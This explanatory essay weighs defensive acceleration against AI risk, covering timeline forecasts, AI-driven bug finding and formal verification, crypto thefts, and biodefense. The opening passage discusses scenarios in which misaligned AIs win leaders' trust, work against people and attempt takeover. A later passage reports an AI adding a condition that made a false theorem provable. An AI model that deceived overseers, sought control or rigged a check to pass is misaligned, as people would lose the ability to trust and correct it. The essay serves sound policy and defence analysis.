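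Buterin conceded that his arguments are all speculative and become more compelling the longer timelines are. He still wants superintelligence to come later, writing that ten years would be safer than three, and thirty safer still. That leaves a narrower disagreement about whether, if nobody slows down, defenses could save people from a misaligned AI that is already in the lead.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario. He asked for a page on what people could start building now, a page on where events begin to differ from *AI 2027*, and up to three pages on how the misaligned AIs fail to take over by about 2035 despite having won the trust of politicians and executives. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on practical questions, such as who builds the tools that protect leaders from manipulation. On Kokotajlo's timeline, nobody can build them before 2028, and by then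 OpenBrain's AI may already be working against anyone who tries.

Buterin doesn't seem to have written it. The nearest thing came a month later, in August 2025, when the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, published a scenario of a d/acc future in 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it, and Buterin was among those they interviewed or asked for feedback. The scenario took months to make, so it can't have begun as an answer to Kokotajlo. The institute wanted to show alternatives to futures with short timelines and centralized control, so the scenario sets aside Kokotajlo's hardest assumptions. Foresight describes it as a starting point for criticism, not a prediction. It came with forecasting questions about its milestones, so people can at least check whether the world is moving in that direction.

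One LessWrong reader wrote a Buterin-inspired version of *AI 2027*. In that story, killer robots and a pandemic frighten governments into regulating AI, and in 2029 the United States and China agree to pause. Open-source developers build some useful tools, but the rescue comes from government action.

The alternative that Kokotajlo's own team wrote also relies on politics. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026 as a recommendation. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. Rodriguez and Cox summarize the extra decade as time for solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping everything reversible. Spreading power is half of what d/acc stands for, but in this plan the time to do it depends on a verified treaty.

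### The forecast of November 2026

During 2026 the team's forecasts moved closer to the dates in the original story. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

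The next update, on 10 November, changed much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. A company would then rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

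Lifland and colleagues take their main evidence from METR, which judged that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. They translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. (Calculating 2^0.8 gives nearly the same number.) Even on its most aggressive settings, their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They estimate that the real world is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

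They then projected this forward in several ways. If the recent pace continues without further acceleration, the superhuman researcher arrives in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about its inputs. Extrapolating from companies' own reports of how much AI helps their staff gives mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median is February 2027, or later if the runs must also match the smaller speed-up in May.

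The result depends heavily on one company. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a speed-up at the lower end would leave much less to explain. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modeling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the conclusion. They also can't yet explain why their previous model was so far off, which is a reason to be careful with the new one.

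If they are right, the original complaint about time gets much stronger. They published less than 14 months before the end of 2027. A hospital group that needs a year to install a security system would barely finish by then, while a group that needs three years to replace its old machines would not, nor would a city that had only begun to think about air filters. A superhuman researcher can't take over the world immediately, though. In *AI 2027* the attack comes about three years after the breakthrough, and if that gap is realistic, physical defenses have until around 2030. But most of that work would happen with help from AIs that, in the critics' view, nobody should trust.

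The faster pace weakens Buterin's case less than one might expect, because his 2025 reply allowed for very fast progress and argued that it helps defenders too. AI that does research faster can also write proofs, fix software and design tests sooner. The harder problem for him is who gets those gains and when. At 1.7 times the earlier pace, a six-month lead is worth about ten months of progress at the old rate, and the leading company may have its best models to itself for much of those six months. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether other companies are keeping up.

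Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher trained soon, and perhaps the model itself. Theft would shorten the lead, but it wouldn't give the world an independent second AI, because a copy of a misaligned model would also be misaligned.

Buterin still hasn't committed to a date for dangerous superintelligence. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (28 November 2026), he describes people who think it may be less than three years away as one of two schools of thought, and says anyone with more than medium confidence about where AI is going is crazy. He rejects "Plan C", in which safety-minded companies race ahead and use their lead for safety work. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, or at least much slower development, followed by an international agreement.

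Such an agreement needs a way to check what other countries' computers are doing. Buterin had noted in 2025 that many technologies for securing hardware would also help verify a treaty on advanced chips. If the November forecast is right, developing these technologies may be the most urgent defensive work, because a treaty has to cover a limited number of data centers, while air filters have to reach nearly every building in the world.

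## Cybersecurity: are flaws being fixed faster than they are exploited?

Proponents and critics of d/acc now rely more on computer security than on any other domain to make their case, because AI already does much of the work there for both attackers and defenders. They agree that AI makes software flaws easier to find, but disagree about what happens next. Defenders have to confirm a flaw, write and release a fix, and get it onto the machines that run the software. Attackers have to find the same flaw and turn it into an exploit, a working method of attack. Easier flaw-finding helps defenders if fixes usually arrive before exploits, because a fixed flaw stays fixed, but it gives attackers more targets if exploits usually arrive first.

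Optimists can point to fuzzers, which feed a program many random or slightly altered inputs to find ones that make it crash. Anthropic recalls that when developers first ran fuzzers at large scale, people worried that attackers would use them too. Attackers did, but fuzzing is now a standard part of defense, and most security tools have ended up helping defenders more. Anthropic concedes that the improvements that make its model Claude Mythos Preview better at repairing flaws also make it better at exploiting them. A fuzzer only finds the crash, and a specialist then has to work out how to exploit it. Mythos can often do the specialist's job as well, so the precedent may not hold.

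### Mozilla's repair of Firefox

Mozilla has published one of the clearest examples of a defender speeding up. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in the Firefox browser in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The AI model Mythos found 271 of April's bugs, which Mozilla fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third of them also with Mythos and the rest with other AI models or older methods such as fuzzing.

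Mozilla had tried earlier models, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on risky parts of the code, but they raised too many false alarms, which take little effort to generate and a long time for developers to refute. Mozilla got past this with a harness, software that lets the model run experiments. When the model reports a possible flaw, it has to build a test case that triggers it, so developers can ignore reports that come without one. Mozilla ran many copies in parallel, each searching one file, and connected them to a pipeline that removes duplicates and tracks each fix. The first fixes came from a collaboration with Anthropic that used the older Claude Opus 4.6. *Hardening Firefox With Mythos* (2026) counts 22 of them in Firefox 148. When Mythos became available, Mozilla only had to swap it into the existing system.

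Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old. Another, in Firefox's table code, shows how a bug can survive years of fuzzing. A web page can tell a table cell to stretch over several rows, and the value zero has a special meaning. Firefox stored the number of rows in a 16-bit field, which can count only to 65,535. If a page used zero in a table with more rows than that, it bypassed the check that should have capped the number, and the field overflowed. Fuzzing makes random changes to a page and will hardly ever produce both conditions at once, but a model that reads the code can work out that both are needed.

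Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate because the victim would have to do something unusual, and 11 were low. One high-severity bug is usually not enough to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each site's code in a sandbox, a process with few permissions, and an attacker normally has to chain several flaws together to get out. Mozilla also doesn't usually build exploits to see which bugs an attacker could use. It treats certain kinds of crash as dangerous and fixes them all, which is quicker than debating each one.

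The failed attacks are at least as encouraging as the fixes. JavaScript objects inherit their default behavior from shared templates called prototypes. Outside researchers had several times escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with the prototypes in its privileged main process. Mozilla froze the prototypes so that nobody could alter them, instead of repairing each case. In 2026 its engineers saw in the logs that the AI models had tried this route many times and failed. A stronger model would presumably fail there too, so such a change should last longer than a patch for a single bug.

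Mozilla needed over 100 people to write and review the fixes, and it reports long days of work. Few software projects could do the same. Mozilla also doesn't think it has found everything. *Hardening Firefox With Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, who works on the browser, as saying that "defenders finally have a chance to win", but winning requires more than finding a lot of bugs. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one (invented figures). The attacker will almost certainly find at least one. If the defender fixes 90, the chance falls only to 40%, and it takes 99 fixes to bring it down to 5%. The last few fixes therefore reduce the risk far more than the first few dozen.

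Nobody knows how many flaws are left in Firefox, so nobody can say how close Mozilla is to fixing them all. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, recalls the security researcher Halvar Flake's comparison of bug-hunting to fishing in a murky lake. When researchers stop finding bugs, there may be none left, or they may need better tools.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

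Formal verification can avoid this uncertainty because a proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. Suppose a program copies a name from a file into a space that holds 100 characters, and the file states the name's length. If the program trusts a stated length of 150, it overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which may let an attacker who wrote the file take control. Testing finds this bug only if one of the files tried triggers it. A proof instead treats the length as an unknown, n. It shows that the program rejects every n above 100, and that copying starts at the first character, moves forward one character at a time and stops at n. The program therefore never writes past the hundredth character, whatever the file contains. If the programmer forgot the check, the proof fails for n above 100, and the step where it fails points to the bug.

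Until recently, formally verifying software took experts years. Software verified this way includes seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported what Claude could do for ordinary software. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, on 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software.

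They started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that each pass an input to some part of a library. They converted these tests automatically into mathematical statements and had Claude prove them in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 entry points, the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has over 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

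The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) and other reports. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. People don't need to read the proofs because the checker verifies them.

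Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Separately, it proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, matches the published standard. This is a much stronger result than an absence of crashes because it establishes that the code behaves correctly.

The 123 libraries are a good target for d/acc because they are free and other software depends on libraries like these. A small company that could never afford a security team benefits from each fix once it updates. Anthropic and Theorem also published their proofs. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on specifying the environment in which a program runs, thanks them for this and releases its own open challenges for other researchers. The work still depended on a leading company's model and budget, which fits less well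 with the idea of spreading power.

### How much the October proofs cover

The proofs concern compiled programs, the instructions a chip actually carries out, and not the source code that people write. This removes the compiler from the list of things that could be wrong. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that it also saves work, because programs in every language end up as machine instructions and need only one model. (Keles puts the proofs at a billion lines, well above the other reports.)

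Working at this level also ties a proof to one kind of chip. Anthropic and Theorem used RISC-V, the free design that appears on Gitcoin's map. Most servers and many laptops use x86 chips, and the same library compiled for x86 is a different program that needs its own proof. This limit may not last long. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described what the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 believe is the first published proof covering a whole x86 program running on Linux. Frontier models and human experts worked together on the proof, which covers one program. Zellic and V12 chose x86, the harder target, because far more machines use it.

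The conditions in the proofs also leave gaps. Anthropic and Theorem modeled a single-threaded Linux program, which does one thing at a time. Many programs do several things at once, and some of the worst flaws appear only when two of them happen in a particular order. A single-threaded model cannot represent these flaws, which include at least two of the dozen Firefox bugs that Mozilla chose to publish. The guarantee also excludes inputs of 64 megabytes or more and any part of a library that the fuzz test never reaches.

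A program can also pass the test and still do something dangerous. If a payment program sends money to the wrong account and then exits normally, the theorem still holds. Security researchers call this a logic bug, a violation of an unwritten rule about how the software should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. It reports on four ways of finding them with language models, of which the simplest worked best. AI can evidently look for these flaws too, but proving that none exist would require somebody to write down the rule.

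### Whether the theorem matches what people want

As proofs become easier to produce, errors are more likely to be in the theorem than in the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects examples of such errors in theorems. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells formal verification, so they have no reason to belittle it. They agree that AI-written formal models are excellent for finding bugs. The head of Anthropic's Claude Code product got 16 sets of fixes this way with a couple of short prompts. But Tolmach and Klaus doubt that such a run can show whether the code is correct.

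In one example, researchers gave an AI the false statement that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45) and asked it to write a formal version. The AI added a condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A checker would accept that proof, and someone who saw only the word "verified" would be misled.

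AI-written descriptions of software have a similar problem. One team asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that keeps copies of data consistent across several machines. Claude essentially described the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. Its description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd itself. Descriptions by the leading models scored near 100% on grammar but around 46% on matching the real code.

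The October study avoids much of this problem. Its proofs apply to the compiled programs themselves, so Claude didn't have to describe the libraries. The theorems came from existing tests, so Claude didn't choose them. However, each theorem is limited by what its test was written to check.

Formally verified software still depends on unproven assumptions. Keles points out that the models of the chip and of Linux could both be wrong, and wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" without naming the property that was proved. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a memory overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language it was written in. The proof had assumed the runtime was sound. In February, Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known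 for verified code. The two companies are in a bitter dispute, and Cryspen responded with an essay on the strengths and limits of formal verification. Both episodes fit the pattern Buterin described, in which the bug appears just outside the part that was proved.

Saxe makes a broader objection. A proof might show that a program is safe whenever its input is safe, but if the program takes its input from trusted websites and a hacker takes over one of them, the proof is still valid and the program is no longer protected. Saxe also imagines a hospital database that only doctors with US citizenship may use, but that also lets in nurse practitioners. If nobody has written the rule down, even a superintelligent reviewer can't tell that the code breaks it. Many attacks don't need a bug, because people can be talked into giving away their passwords. Saxe still wants defenders to fix as many bugs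 as they can, since each fix makes an attacker's work more expensive.

### Why Buterin expects defenders to win

Buterin accepts most of these points. Coinlive's summary of his May essay also lists hardware side channels, which let an attacker learn a secret from physical clues, such as how long a chip takes to do a calculation, even if the code has no flaws. He is confident in proofs because they can remove the advantage of having more computing power. When both sides are searching for flaws, the side with more computing power can find what the other missed. But once a defender has proved that a program never writes outside its memory, an attacker can spend a billion dollars looking for a way to make it do so and find nothing. Galois, a firm that has long sold formal verification, similarly hopes that security will stop depending on the race to patch the next flaw.

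This argument is strong for programs that have a proof, but only for the property proved. Attackers will turn to other routes, such as Saxe's compromised websites and stolen passwords, but those are often slower and need the victim's help. For d/acc supporters, the question is how soon ordinary organizations will run verified software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why verification is rare: the tools are missing, using them is costly, and people may not adopt verified code even when it exists. AI has clearly cut the cost. Proofs about compiled programs may also help with the tools, since old languages such as COBOL lack the precise definitions that a proof about source code needs. Neither development ensures that organizations such as hospitals will replace their old software.

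### How long a fix takes to arrive

The critics' case depends mainly on this last stage. The best-known figures for it are older than the models that now write exploits. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, calculated that in 2018–19 attackers started using a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out. In 2023 the average was five days. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that, once patches were available, organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US government knew to be under attack.

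AI has probably shortened the first interval since then. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a test in which Anthropic gave each model 250 tries, five for each flaw, at turning a known crash in Firefox into a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times (72.4%) and partly succeeded another 29 times. Opus 4.6, the earlier model, succeeded twice. Anthropic had switched off the browser's sandbox and other protections, so these attacks would not work on an ordinary user. In a separate exercise, Anthropic turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into full control of the machine in under a day, for less than $2,000.

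A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, and AI makes the comparison quick. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update.

The figures from Mandiant and Verizon can be combined in a rough calculation. If half of the machines still unpatched are fixed every H days, the share still unpatched when attacks begin on day T is 0.5^(T/H).

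| Attacks begin after | Half patched in 55 days | Half patched in 14 days | Half patched in 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 45% open | 4% open | Almost none |
| 5 days | 94% open | 78% open | 18% open |
| 1 day | 99% open | 95% open | 71% open |

At the 55-day patching pace, the fall in attackers' time to exploit a flaw from 63 days to five roughly doubled the share of machines exposed on the first day of attacks. A further fall to one day would add only about five percentage points, because nearly all machines are already exposed. Defenders therefore have much more to gain from speeding up than attackers do. An organization that went from 55 days to two would be much better off than it was in 2023, even against attackers who need only a day.

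Patching is less regular than this in practice. Browsers and phones largely update themselves, so Mozilla's fixes reach most users quickly, but a forgotten router may never be patched. Some machines stay vulnerable for years, which the average doesn't show. They include the computers in Ellis's examples that nobody dares to touch.

Delays also occur before there is a patch to install. Help Net Security reports that no human has checked most of the bugs that Mythos found. Anthropic's disclosure program, whose public dashboard was updated in November (Anthropic, 2026), uses outside security firms to help sort the model's candidates. A project's maintainer gets a private warning and time to write a fix only after somebody has validated the flaw. If a model produced 1,000 candidates a week and reviewers could check 100, the backlog would grow by 900 a week however fast people installed patches.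 An attacker with a similar model may find the same flaws in the meantime, so the outcome also depends on who has such models and how early they get them.

### What thieves took in 2026

Cryptocurrency provides unusually good evidence about harm because the software holds the money directly and records every transfer in public, which makes successful attacks hard to hide. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* cites counts from PeckShield, a firm that tracks these thefts, which recorded 16 hacks in January 2026 and similar numbers in February and March. The count then rose to about 40 a month from April to June and reached a record 50 in August.

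Losses did not rise with the number of hacks. Thieves took $136 million in August, about half of July's total, or an average of $2.7 million per hack. zkSecurity, a company that audits cryptographic software, infers that attackers now target smaller projects too. Understanding an obscure protocol used to take a specialist weeks, and the reward was seldom worth the time. zkSecurity calls this protection "accidental shelter" and thinks AI has removed it. The same pattern would follow from the dental-practice example.

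The details of the thefts support the critics more than the totals do. In May, thieves took $10.8 million from the exchange network THORChain, which was still exposed to a published vulnerability in its method of signing transactions. In June, attackers twice drained Aztec Connect, a service its developers had already retired, for about $2.2 million each time. In two other cases, which zkSecurity counts as the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge systems, the developers hadn't properly finished the initial setup. An AI model would have spotted that mistake from a very simple prompt. Friendly hackers rescued about $1.5 million in one case before thieves could take it, and a thief took only 5 ETH in the other.

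Defenders' existing tools could have found all of these flaws. A better bug-finder would not have protected THORChain, because people failed to act on what they already knew. zkSecurity therefore expects validation and timely repair to become the bottleneck. It sells AI-assisted audits, so it has an interest in alarming its customers, but it also admits that its own AI auditor missed bugs that its staff later found.

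Cryptocurrency isn't typical, however, because a thief who breaks into a wallet has the money within seconds, while someone who breaks into a hospital has to negotiate a ransom. The monthly counts also don't show how many hacks involved AI, and more projects or higher prices can attract more thieves. Still, a tripling between January and August is hard to reconcile with the view that defenders of cryptocurrency software are pulling ahead.

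### Hurried patches and broken cryptography

Defenders can't install every patch at once, because patches can break systems. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The Associated Press reported that neither the companies nor the government had evidence that the outages were connected or came from a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

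One confirmed case is weak evidence of a trend, but the trade-off behind it is real. Suppose that testing a patch takes a week, that skipping the test adds a 2% chance of an outage, and that a break-in does ten times as much damage as an outage. If the daily risk of a break-in through the flaw is 0.01%, waiting a week is as harmful as a 0.7% chance of an outage, and the organization should test first. If AI raises the daily risk to 0.1%, waiting is as harmful as a 7% chance of an outage, and the organization should install the patch immediately. More outages may therefore mean that defenders are responding sensibly to a greater threat, but they are still additional harm and should count against defense in any assessment.

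Weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms are worse than either case, because patching a single program cannot fix them. Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that they had found such weaknesses. They had already told the US government, and they did not name the algorithms. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

For defenders, the order of events was about as good as it could have been. Companies that wanted to fix the problem seem to have found it first, they kept the methods secret, and standards that the findings don't affect already existed. Even so, the two companies plan to finish switching to those newer standards only in the first half of 2027. They may need around half a year despite having excellent engineers, plenty of money and earlier warning than almost anyone, so a regional bank or a water company will surely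 take longer. On 2 December the NSA had told the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move.

Switching also protects only future messages. Anyone who has recorded encrypted traffic can read it later if a practical attack appears. This is a smaller version of Buterin's problem with transitions, because defenders may end up with stronger cryptography but still lose some secrets sent before the switch.

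### Evidence that would move each side

Buterin's forecast of a hard transition followed by safer software implies that serious flaws in a given piece of code eventually run out. Mozilla can test this better than almost anyone, because its pipeline makes it trivial to swap in a new model. It could run each stronger model over the parts of Firefox that haven't changed since the last search, leaving out new features because they bring new bugs, and publish the number of high-severity bugs found. If the number falls from 180 to 40 and then to five, the flaws are running out. If every new model finds another hundred or more in the same old code, optimists should conclude that the transition has no visible end and that only proofs, not searching, can finish it.

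The critics' claim is about installing fixes, so the fairest test of it would be the table's main quantity, the share of machines still vulnerable on the day attacks began. Somebody would have to measure this for each serious flaw and report small organizations separately from large ones. If the share stayed near 90% among schools, clinics and small companies, that would support the critics, however many flaws the large software makers fixed. If it fell below half and stayed there for a year while models kept improving, the critics would have to give up their claim that defenders are too slow to benefit from AI.

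## Biology: which protections have left the laboratory

No biological defense spreads as fast as a browser fix, which can reach most users overnight. People have to inject vaccines, install germicidal lamps, collect sewage samples and check DNA orders, and someone has to keep paying for the work. The protections that d/acc supporters list most often have therefore reached very different stages of deployment.

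### A vaccine in 14 people

In January 2025 Buterin counted open-source vaccines as progress without naming one. The clearest example since then is PVX-001, a Covid vaccine from PopVax, a company in Hyderabad, India, that Balvi helped to fund. PopVax's founder, Sankaran (2026), reports in *PopVax Goes Clinical* that the first two volunteers received it in Melbourne on 31 August 2026. By 6 October, 14 of the planned 36 healthy adults had received a dose, and none had reported a serious side effect.

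PopVax wants a vaccine that still works after the virus mutates. PVX-001 contains messenger RNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a protein. Copies of the protein assemble into a tiny ball that shows the immune system the same piece of the virus many times. Gardasil, the HPV vaccine, also uses such balls, but a factory has to build them, and Sankaran writes that the current version takes up to four years to make. PopVax's whole production process takes a week. In mice, this design produced more than 20 times the level of virus-blocking antibodies produced by the same dose of RNA from an approved first-generation vaccine, and the antibodies also worked against several later variants.

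The Melbourne trial measures safety and immune response, so it can't show whether the vaccine prevents infection, and the vaccine has not yet prevented any harm. PopVax plans to make it open-source after the trial ends. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* reports that Buterin announced in March that the d/acc roadmap was "shipping". That was fair as a description of output, since PopVax had made its first batch for human use, but nobody received a dose for another five months.

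Buterin's 2023 target was a vaccine within a month of an outbreak. A one-week production process fits within that target, but human trials take longer. PopVax dosed 14 people in 36 days, and at that pace the last of the trial's 36 participants would get the vaccine about three months after the first. Early trials start slowly on purpose, and regulators could go faster in an emergency, especially if they already knew that the same kind of RNA in the same fatty coating was safe. That safety evidence may be the best reason for d/acc supporters to care about the trial. Sankaran expects its data to speed up vaccines for rabies, hepatitis C, tuberculosis and Strep A. In March he expected four further vaccines to reach trials by the next year, but in October he allowed two years.

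Buterin had also hoped for nasal vaccines. By the end of May, 36 mucosal Covid vaccines, which act on surfaces such as the lining of the nose, had reached clinical trials, according to PLOS Blogs' *A Bumper Month of Clinical Trial News* (2026). One of them, a nasal vaccine designed for low-resource communities, has finished recruiting for its trial in Africa. Judging the field by Balvi's grantees alone would underestimate it.

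### Cleaner air

Buterin relies more on clean air than on any vaccine, because clean air works before anyone has identified the virus. Far-UVC lamps can clean the air while people are in the room. *Exploring Far-UVC*, a summary of a report by the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, describes a laboratory study in which the lamps cleaned the air as fast as replacing all of it 184 times an hour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends at least five air changes an hour, and hospital operating rooms need 20.

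The 184 figure is easy to overinterpret. In a simple model where someone gives off virus at a steady rate in a room with well-mixed air, the amount of virus in the air is inversely proportional to how fast the air is cleaned. The table compares each rate with a stuffy room that gets one air change an hour.

| Air changes per hour | Virus left in the air |
|---|---|
| 1 (stuffy room) | 100% |
| 5 (CDC recommendation) | 20% |
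| 20 (operating room) | 5% |
| 184 (far-UVC study) | 0.5% |

Going from one air change an hour to five removes 80% of the virus, and going from five to 184 removes only another 19.5%. The recommended five changes therefore provide most of the benefit, and ordinary filters can achieve them in many rooms. They would deliver roughly the fourfold cut in transmission that Buterin assumed in his reply to Kokotajlo about an AI-made plague. The model overstates the benefit of filters, because it ignores people who infect each other at close range before the air reaches the filter.

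This recommendation is not binding, and nobody seems to keep a regular count of how many rooms meet it. Far-UVC is further behind. *Exploring Far-UVC* describes it as largely unknown outside academic and niche research circles, and says real-world data on its safety and effectiveness are still to come.

*Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (Works in Progress, 10 March 2025) presents Blueprint Biosecurity's plan for getting that data, which is modeled on the stages of drug approval. Researchers would first measure how much light real rooms need and finish studying its effects on people and air chemistry. They would then test whether the lamps prevent illness by running cluster-randomized trials, which assign whole groups of people, such as everyone in a building, to get the lamps or not, and compare how many fall ill.

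Health authorities won't endorse the lamps without real-world data, and buyers are waiting for an endorsement. With few buyers, the lamps stay expensive, so few buildings install them and little real-world data accumulates. A funder could end this delay by paying for the trials, which is probably among the best uses of philanthropic money in this field.

### Sewage monitoring grew quickly and then shrank

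*d/acc* describes an imagined 2042 in which wastewater monitoring has already helped stop two potential pandemics. This monitoring has gone further beyond the laboratory than anything else on the list. Infected people shed many viruses into the sewers, so testing the water entering a treatment plant gives information about a whole town without anyone visiting a doctor.

The CDC started its national wastewater surveillance network in late 2020 with 295 sites covering about 12% of Americans. By 2024 it had over 1,800 sites covering about 45%, according to *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026). The network can also change targets quickly. When bird flu spread among dairy cattle in 2024, the number of sites testing for that type of flu rose from 25 to 551.

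The median time from sampling to reporting the data also fell, from 14 days in 2022 to seven in 2023. If cases double every three days, an outbreak grows about 25-fold during a 14-day delay and fivefold during a seven-day one. The three-day warning SecureBio is working toward would cut that growth to twofold.

The network clearly detects known diseases. The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026) reports that scientists found a new Covid variant, BA.3.2, in the sewage of about 20 states before they found it in an American patient. Researchers in Cook County, Illinois, traced a measles signal to a single patient. When polio returned to New York State in 2022, sewage testing showed how far it had spread, which doctors could not have seen because most infected people never fall ill. But most of the testing uses forms of PCR, which miss unfamiliar sequences, and a new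 pathogen from a laboratory might not resemble any of the 31 targets for which the network accepted results by 2024.

It is unclear how much harm sewage monitoring has prevented, because a warning protects people only if someone acts on it. To measure this, researchers would have to compare towns that acted on a sewage warning with similar towns that received none.

The network has also shrunk, from 1,967 sites in 2023 to 1,871 in 2024 and about 1,300 on the CDC's map by June 2026. The population covered fell much less, from roughly 150 million to 144 million. Some of the later drop in sites may come from a change in counting, since the 2024 figure includes sites that sent in samples at any time during the year.

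Funding explains much of this. In an advocacy letter, the National Environmental Health Association says the CDC has spent over $500 million in one-time funding on state programs, which is close to the total given by all the defensive philanthropies counted earlier. The association says no money would be left for the national program after 30 September 2026. In February, Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) had been more hopeful, after a new spending law. But by June, Maxwell School's *Larsen Speaks to Newsweek About Funding Cuts* (2026) described a proposal to cut the program from $125 million a year to $25 million.

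*National COVID-19 trends, September 29* (Ladyzhets, 2026) reported that data from about 200 sites would stop while the CDC changed contractors. The CDC called the gap brief, but it affected about 15% of the June network. State funding is more secure. Seven of the eight health departments that answered The Sick Times had money until at least mid-2027.

The American Society for Microbiology asked Congress for $120 million a year, or about 83 cents per person covered, to keep the sewage monitoring network at about its current size. If a protection this cheap, with support in both parties, can't get a permanent budget line, funding for air filters in every school looks hard to win. The cuts also extend beyond sewage monitoring. CBS News' *New disease threats follow Trump administration's health program cuts* describes mounting risks after deep cuts to federal health agencies, though the timing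 doesn't prove that the cuts caused them.

### Screening DNA orders

Screening is meant to keep attackers from obtaining dangerous DNA. Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from companies, and companies that screen compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Until recently, screening was mostly voluntary.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that print them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with a tool that NIST, a federal standards agency, has verified.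 New benchtop machines must refuse jobs that such a tool hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The US policy on synthetic DNA came 15 months after its deadline and takes full effect only in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes a *Science* report in which Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do the work. The rules don't cover privately funded buyers or the benchtop machines that laboratories already own. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but thinks the 50-letter threshold leaves a way around it.

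Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep American customers, which could spread screening faster than a treaty would. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

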